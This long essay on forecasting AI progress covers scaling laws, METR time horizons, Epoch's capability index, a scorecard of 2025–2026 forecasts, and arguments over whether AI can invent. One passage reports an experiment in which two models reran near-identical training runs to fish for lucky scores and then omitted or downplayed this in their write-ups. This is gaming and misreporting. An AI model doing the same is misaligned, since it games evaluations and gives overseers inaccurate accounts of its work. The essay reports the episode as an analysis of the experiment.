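The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 had years of data on AI progress, which had been very regular on three measures. The first is the error a model makes when it predicts text, which falls smoothly as companies use more computation for training. The second is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The third is an index that combines dozens of benchmarks.

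### Computation and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Researchers grade it by its *loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computation $C$ used in training:

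$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the computation used to train it. Wright's law has the same form, with cost falling as cumulative production grows. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and some of the paper's trends held over a ten-million-fold range.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of its training text. If $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens, their formula is

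$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The 1.69 is the lowest loss the formula allows, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan's team had advised spending most extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much training text. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher.

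The losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 3%, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam of academic subjects and Gopher scored 60%. Although loss is easy to forecast, it is hard to tell from loss alone what a model will be able to do.

Shortly after it began training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It also predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems fairly well, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

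These laws describe only the initial training on text, and companies have since found other uses for computation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers of progress and judges that all have kept working so far: initial training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score), longer thinking before each answer, and better software around the model. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's a year earlier, though they stressed that companies disclose too little to be sure. If they were right, a forecaster who relied on the scaling laws alone would have expected little progress in a year when there was a lot.

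### Why scores can jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, which they called *emergent*. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Such abilities seemed hard to forecast because the small models' scores showed no sign of the later improvement.

A smooth trend can produce such a jump. Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps, all of which must be done correctly, and that each tenfold increase in computation halves the chance of an error at each step.

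| Relative computation | Error per step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 73% |

The first two models would probably both score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so someone recording only finished answers would see no progress from the first tenfold increase, even though the error rate had halved.

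Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most emergent abilities come from scoring rules of this kind. They found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing rules. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the jumps mostly became gradual improvements. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

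This doesn't account for every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss and found some tests on which scores, even with partial credit, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, because a proof with one false step in 20 is invalid and a program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't.

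Schaeffer's result still helps forecasters decide what to measure. In the example, anyone who recorded the error per step in the first three rows could have predicted the other three.

### The time horizon

The usual benchmark is also too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, so it gives forecasters only a few years of useful data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a way around this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by timing how long skilled people take to do them.

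METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their times on each task they complete. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR checks for runs in which the system cheated, and fits a curve to the rest. In a simplified notation, the curve is

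$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $P$ is the system's chance of success, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = H$ the chance is one half, so $H$ is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose $H$ is 40 hours and $b$ is 0.8. The system then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes. A headline about a week-long horizon and a complaint about failures on ten-minute jobs can describe the same system. (METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would need many more very short tasks.)

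The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR first estimated that it doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023. The older set of tasks had given 165.3 days for models since 2023, so changing the tasks made recent progress look about a quarter faster.

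By November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to METR's latest update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The update found that the length of tasks models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold per year.

### How good is the ruler?

METR has been running out of tasks that the best models fail. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update includes much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

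Estimates of a model's time horizon can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's own calculation treats each time as exact and ignores people who gave up, so *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for both. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error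 that grows with task length could change the slope. This could have happened if, for example, METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and the published data can't rule that out.

A forecaster can tolerate a factor of 2.3, which is only a little over four months of progress at the current rate. An uneven scale would be a bigger problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the fast growth in those years may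 be due to the uneven scale. This can't explain the growth since then, when horizons rose from under an hour to about a week.

### An index of many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale. It requires at least four scores for each model. Any two models can be compared, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

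The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steep the curve is. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the gap between those two models.

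Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-4.5, which came from that very large training run, scored 138. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 143 two months earlier.

A steady rise in the index can look anything but steady on one test. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and $a = 0.25$. At 14 points a year, these results come half a year apart:

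| Best model's index | 139 | 146 | 153 | 160 | 167 | 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.5% | 3% | 15% | 50% | 85% | 97% |

The score barely moves in the first half-year and then rises from 15% to 85% within a year. A forecaster who saw it rise from 3% to 15% and expected another 12 points would predict 27%, but the actual score would be 50%. An error of half a year in the index would put the predicted score off by 35 points in the middle of the table, but by only 2 or 3 at the start.

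On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174, beating the 169 of GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A trend line fitted to record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 rises by 14 points a year and gives about 168 for 9 November, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note that this is a single data point. Individual scores are also uncertain by about three points either way, equivalent to nearly three months of progress on that trend. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian method that gives better-justified ranges and changed recent scores by only about one point on average (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

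The index rises linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially, which is consistent because the two scales have different units. If 14 points and a tenfold horizon both describe one year's progress, each point corresponds to about 18% more task length. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that neither scale has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so they can't show whether AI itself is improving exponentially. He is right, but a forecaster can predict next year's index without settling that question. The objection matters more for judging whether next year's 14 points will change the world more than last year's did.

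### The change of pace in 2024

Progress on both measures sped up in 2024, so anyone extrapolating either one now has two slopes to consider. Epoch AI estimates that the index grew about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

Reasoning models and the reinforcement learning behind them probably caused the acceleration, though the first such models appeared five months after the date Epoch AI gives for it in the index. This gap may not mean much, because the method fits a single breakpoint and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. Estimates from before 2023 are also very uncertain, which makes the earlier slope hard to determine.

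The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and most of the benchmarks with long records test those subjects. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

The trend may have changed slope again since then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and found capabilities there advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this estimate.

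### How the forecasts did

Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his forecasts and other people's with what had happened. Most of the results below come from that comparison. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
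|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
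| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. He suggests that when company heads predicted an event within six months, a forecast of 6 to 18 months would have done well.

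The last row shows the largest miss, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median answer implied a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was 21 months. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

Such survey answers were never precise, though. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Those are nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

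At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and made many numerical predictions that could be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing each quantity's rate of change with the scenario's. Overall, events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

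Individual measures varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The 80% time horizon advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but that curve contained a mistake, and the horizon almost exactly matched the corrected one. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that the scenario predicted a rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion.

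*AI 2027* presented its scenario as the single most likely course of events, with slower progress more likely than faster. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario is therefore roughly in line with the forecast. Most readers considered the forecast extreme, but it came closer than the median expert's.

### Which slope to extend

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses, and both are about rates. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old trend, so he often chose a number halfway between. It continued. He also treated benchmark points as equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. (This works only near the bottom of the S-curve, since a score of 60% can't double.)

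His uncertainty about the slope was reasonable at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. Models hadn't reached it, so 2025 looked a bit slow to anyone who had expected them to.

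Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because recent progress might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Here is how far five hours grows in a year at each of the proposed rates:

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Horizon after one year |
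|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend, as estimated in 2025 | 17 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 20 hours |
| 135 days | First part of 2025 | 33 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 50 hours |

The outcome in November was about 40 hours, at the top of Cotra's range. Her method was right, but she gave too much weight to the older data. Within weeks of making the forecast, she already thought it looked too low because of the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

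The index gives the same result over a longer period. The best model in April 2024 scored about 128. Adding 8 points a year gives 148 for November 2026, roughly the level OpenAI's o3-pro had reached by June 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives 166, and the actual score was 174. As with cost forecasts, the error from a wrong slope grows with every year of the forecast, and in 2025 the new slope was based on only about a year of data.

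### What a score means in practice

An accurate forecast of METR's time horizons can still mislead the people who use it. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. METR also times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for a newly hired contractor, who may take much longer than someone who knows the project. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is checked automatically.

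METR tested this in its November update with tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models some of its own office work. None of the six, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

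Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI to estimate an 80% time horizon for real work inside each company. The horizons expected from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

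The gap is surely real, but an 80% horizon exaggerates it. The system discussed earlier has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 7 hours. If 19% of tasks in an office fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or an instruction nobody could follow, its success rate drops from $P(t)$ to $0.81 \times P(t)$. The 50% horizon then falls from 40 hours to 22, but the 80% horizon falls from 7 hours to 10 minutes, because those tasks alone account for 19 of the 20 percentage points of failure that an 80% horizon allows. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. His benchmark figures are also extrapolations, since METR had not reliably measured horizons that long.

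The 10-minute figure may still be the right one for someone deciding whether to let an AI do a job unsupervised. The 22-hour figure should matter more to a planner worried about an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

People have misjudged in both directions how well benchmark results carry over to other work. Readers of METR's chart tended to expect too much of AI in ordinary work, while Todd expected too little of it in mathematics. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having the new ideas that an open problem needs. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and solved hundreds of open problems within about a month. Benchmark results may have carried over much better in mathematics than in office work because proofs can be checked.

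### Extrapolation against judgement

Ignoring the experts and extending the trend line would still have required judgement, because the forecast depended on which doubling time was chosen. METR's March 2025 paper makes a good test, since it came out before *AI 2027* and the LEAP panel's forecasts. It put the best horizon at around 50 minutes, for a model released in February 2025, and gave a doubling time of seven months, but warned that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Over the 21 months from that model's release to November 2026, seven-month doublings give a horizon of about 7 hours, while four-month doublings, in line with the faster recent pace, give about 32. The first forecast would have been badly wrong and the second fairly good.

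Even the slower trend line did better than the researchers who expected a Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in 2054, but it was a forecast of something different. No trend in 2024 measured progress towards famous open problems, so none could be extended to predict when one would be solved. Experts were least accurate on that milestone and much closer on quantities with a long record. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by 2026, which a naive reading of the capability trends would have got wrong.

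Past cost trends offer some guidance on which slope to use. Farmer and Lafond found that one fast year often follows another, which favours the recent slope. But they also found that forecasts improve with more years of data, which favours the long-run slope. A forecaster in 2025 could have weighted the two slopes and stated a wide range. Cotra did roughly this, and the actual result was near the edge of her range.

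The record of AI forecasts is biased towards showing that they were too slow. People write questions about benchmarks on which current models score poorly, because a benchmark near its ceiling makes a dull question, and low scores have the most room to rise faster than forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, where the top score was already above 70% in early 2025, forecasters overestimated progress. Respondents to one survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the best result was 81%.

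The misses are also far from independent, so six in the same direction are closer to one or two separate errors. One change in method raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and probably increased revenue, and a forecaster who missed it would be wrong about all of these.

The timing of the scoring adds a further bias, because Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, when most questions about the end of 2026 were still open. A forecast that was too low could already have been proved wrong, if AI had passed the predicted number, but one that was too high could not yet have been. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would be earning at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of December, which he thinks may be too optimistic, was still unresolved.

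## When AI systems do the inventing

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will keep working the same way. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so the trend in AI capability depends partly on how much of that research they can take over. The leading companies are trying to automate all of it. Kauffman thinks no AI system of the present kind can do one part of inventing.

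### Unpredictable but not unprestatable

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, accept that AI systems produce surprising things and that there are limits on how well anyone can predict their output. But they don't think surprise is enough for real invention, which they think comes from unprestatable processes. Their examples are evolution, as Longo and colleagues argue, and some human art. They describe current AI systems as "to some extent, unpredictable but not unprestatable".

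The reasoning behind this comes mostly from two earlier papers, and goes roughly like this:

1. An *affordance* is an opportunity that something offers to an agent with a goal, as a stone offers a way to crack a nut.
2. Nobody can list all the affordances of a thing in advance. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, go further and argue that set theory doesn't apply to affordances, so there can be no mathematical theory of them.
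3. What nobody can list, no algorithm can handle. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, conclude that only organisms can exploit new affordances.
4. Current AI systems run algorithms. They can search a space of possibilities that somebody has given them, but they can't enlarge it.

The 2022 paper infers that true artificial general intelligence is impossible within the present approach to AI.

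Step 3 is the weak one, because Kauffman's screwdriver argument showed at most that no procedure is guaranteed to find a new use. A program can still find one by trial and error.

It is also hard to say what space a language model has been given. The obvious candidate is the set of all texts it could write. This set is finite at any fixed length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. But the same set contains everything a person could write at that length in those tokens, including papers not yet published. If a finite set of possible texts meant that language models can't invent, it would mean that people can't either. We could instead define the space by the uses of what language models write, but nobody has listed those either.

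So the difference has to lie elsewhere, and the 2022 paper attributes it to the agency of organisms. An animal has to find food or die, so a new use for something can matter to it in a way that nothing matters to a program. That may well be true, but it helps explain why a search starts and doesn't obviously limit what the search can find.

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* tries to answer such critics by pointing out that a language model's behaviour can't always be repeated exactly. But behaviour that can't be repeated exactly can still have a fixed set of possible outcomes, as a roll of a die does.

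### Three discoveries in mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and well-chosen grids give somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed $\delta > 0$ the count stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large.

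The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, it held that if such a map stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Even a search limited to three-dimensional maps of degree five or less, with only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients, would have about 10^80 maps to try.

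OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took a much larger effort. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that, in the equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity.

All three results lie in spaces that formal rules had defined long before. A polynomial map is a list of coefficients, and a proof is a string of symbols that a checker accepts. Roli, Succi and Kauffman can therefore accept all three without giving up their claim. But Claude's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that one of the most admired human achievements in mathematics lies in the same kind of space, so these results can't show what separates people from machines.

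They do count against a weaker belief that people often attach to the claim, that searching a given space yields only routine results. The Navier–Stokes case is the least clear example because people dispute where the method came from. If Buckmaster is right, a person had the central idea and the agents carried it out.

### What evidence could decide it

A fair test of the claim that only organisms can find new uses for tools would have to compare the uses that AI systems and people find. A panel could list every use it can think of for a set of tools, and AI systems and human teams could then each work with those tools for a month. Judges would count how often each group finds and carries out a use that isn't on the list. If the AI systems do this about as often as the people, the claim is false in any sense that affects results. If they never do it in many trials, the claim becomes much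 more plausible.

Roli and his co-authors might reply that the test doesn't address their claim. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish between judging creativity by its results and judging it by the process behind them. If Roli and his co-authors are making a claim about process, no discovery could refute it, and it is a philosophical question that forecasters don't need to settle.

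Even if the claim is true, it doesn't make AI easier to forecast. A complete list of possible proofs doesn't show which theorem mathematicians will prove next. People can also find unlisted uses for what an AI system makes, whether or not the system could have found them itself.

### Inventing a training method

A more practical test is whether AI can invent techniques that improve AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of SDPO, a technique human researchers had recently published, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

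Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's reached 35% of it on a generous reading, but made training much slower. At equal running time, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, it reached 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its own working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. This is the nearest thing in the experiment to a new affordance, since the models used the scoring rule in a way its designers didn't want, but the trick isn't new, because human researchers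 have long fished for lucky results.

I would not read too much into a comparison with one successful human paper, because most human attempts at a new training method also fail, and nobody publishes the failures.

Epoch AI did not give human teams the same chips and deadline, so the experiment can't show how often people would have matched SDPO.

The follow-up tests are more informative about what went wrong. The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, yet they still fell short of its results, so having the idea was evidently not enough. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning the method's source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad experiments.

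Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran its own autonomous research trials without internet access. It found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled existing ones.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but has no mechanism for generating new explanatory hypotheses. He uses Einstein's general relativity as his test case. This would explain why AI systems have succeeded in mathematics but had weak results in machine learning. The difference could also arise because a computer can check a proof reliably, while checking a training method takes an expensive run with a noisy score. Models had trouble with SDPO even when they already had the idea, which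 favours this second explanation, at least in part.

### Parts of the job

AI systems do much better on pieces of research than on whole projects. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

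These percentages depend on which tasks the staff chose to give the agents. They understate the real improvement if staff began trusting the agents with harder work during the year, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

The figures are also compatible with Epoch AI's result. Suppose a project requires success on five such tasks. If the tasks are independent, a 46% success rate gives the agents about a 2% chance of finishing the project alone. At 23%, the chance was about 0.06%. Doubling the success rate on single tasks made finishing 32 times as likely, but anyone tracking only whether projects were finished would still have seen failure nearly every time.

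AI systems do succeed at some longer tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. In June, Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It also said that full self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, had not happened yet.

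To measure the combined effect of this help, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team examined internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, at least on well-defined tasks. The team is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

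The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### What feedback does to a date

Even a weak feedback from AI to AI research can move a forecast by years. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of capability takes six months, and each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

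$$6\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}\right) = 6\times\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}\ \text{months}.$$

If $r$ is below 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within $6/(1-r)$ months, so it must fail before then. The growth equation for recombination has the same problem. The table gives the time to ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase.

| $r$ | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Formula becomes infinite |
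|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.6 months | 96 months | never |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 0.95 | 5.7 months | 48 months | month 120 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 months | 39 months | month 60 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 27 months | month 30 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 months | 19 months | month 20 |

The first three doublings would take a total of 16.3 months if $r = 0.9$ and 14.6 months if $r = 0.8$. Scores on Epoch AI's index are uncertain by nearly three months of progress, so the data could easily fit both. By the tenth doubling, the two forecasts are a year apart.

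Two things determine $r$. Say that each doubling of capability makes research $s$ times as fast, but that the next doubling needs $d$ times as much research, because the easy improvements have gone. Then

$$r = \frac{d}{s}.$$

If AI makes research 25% faster with each doubling and improvements don't get harder, $r$ is 0.8. If each doubling also needs 12.5% more research than the last, $r$ is 0.9. If it needs 30% more, $r$ is above 1 and progress slows down, even though AI keeps speeding up the research. Predicting an explosion therefore requires evidence that AI speeds up research faster than improvements get harder, not just evidence that it helps researchers.

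### A year of revised dates

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, illustrate this sensitivity. The group published a new forecasting model on December 31, 2025, and revised its forecast dates three times in 2026.

| Revision | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
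| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The *automated coder* milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The *superhuman AI researcher* milestone is reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. The second milestone is presumably harder to reach, so the November dates moved even further than the table suggests.

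The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR had released its new set of tasks, and new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become far more popular, and Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February.

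Part of Kokotajlo's shift came from lowering his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so the lower requirement accounts for roughly a third of his 18-month shift.

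According to the AI Futures Project, the August revision added two more ways to forecast coding automation, one based on revenue and one on *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up the people who use it. The forecast dates hardly changed. METR published its study of Anthropic after the revision.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call that study the biggest single reason for the November change. They calculate that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a log scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model implied less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

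They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of uplift | mid 2028 |
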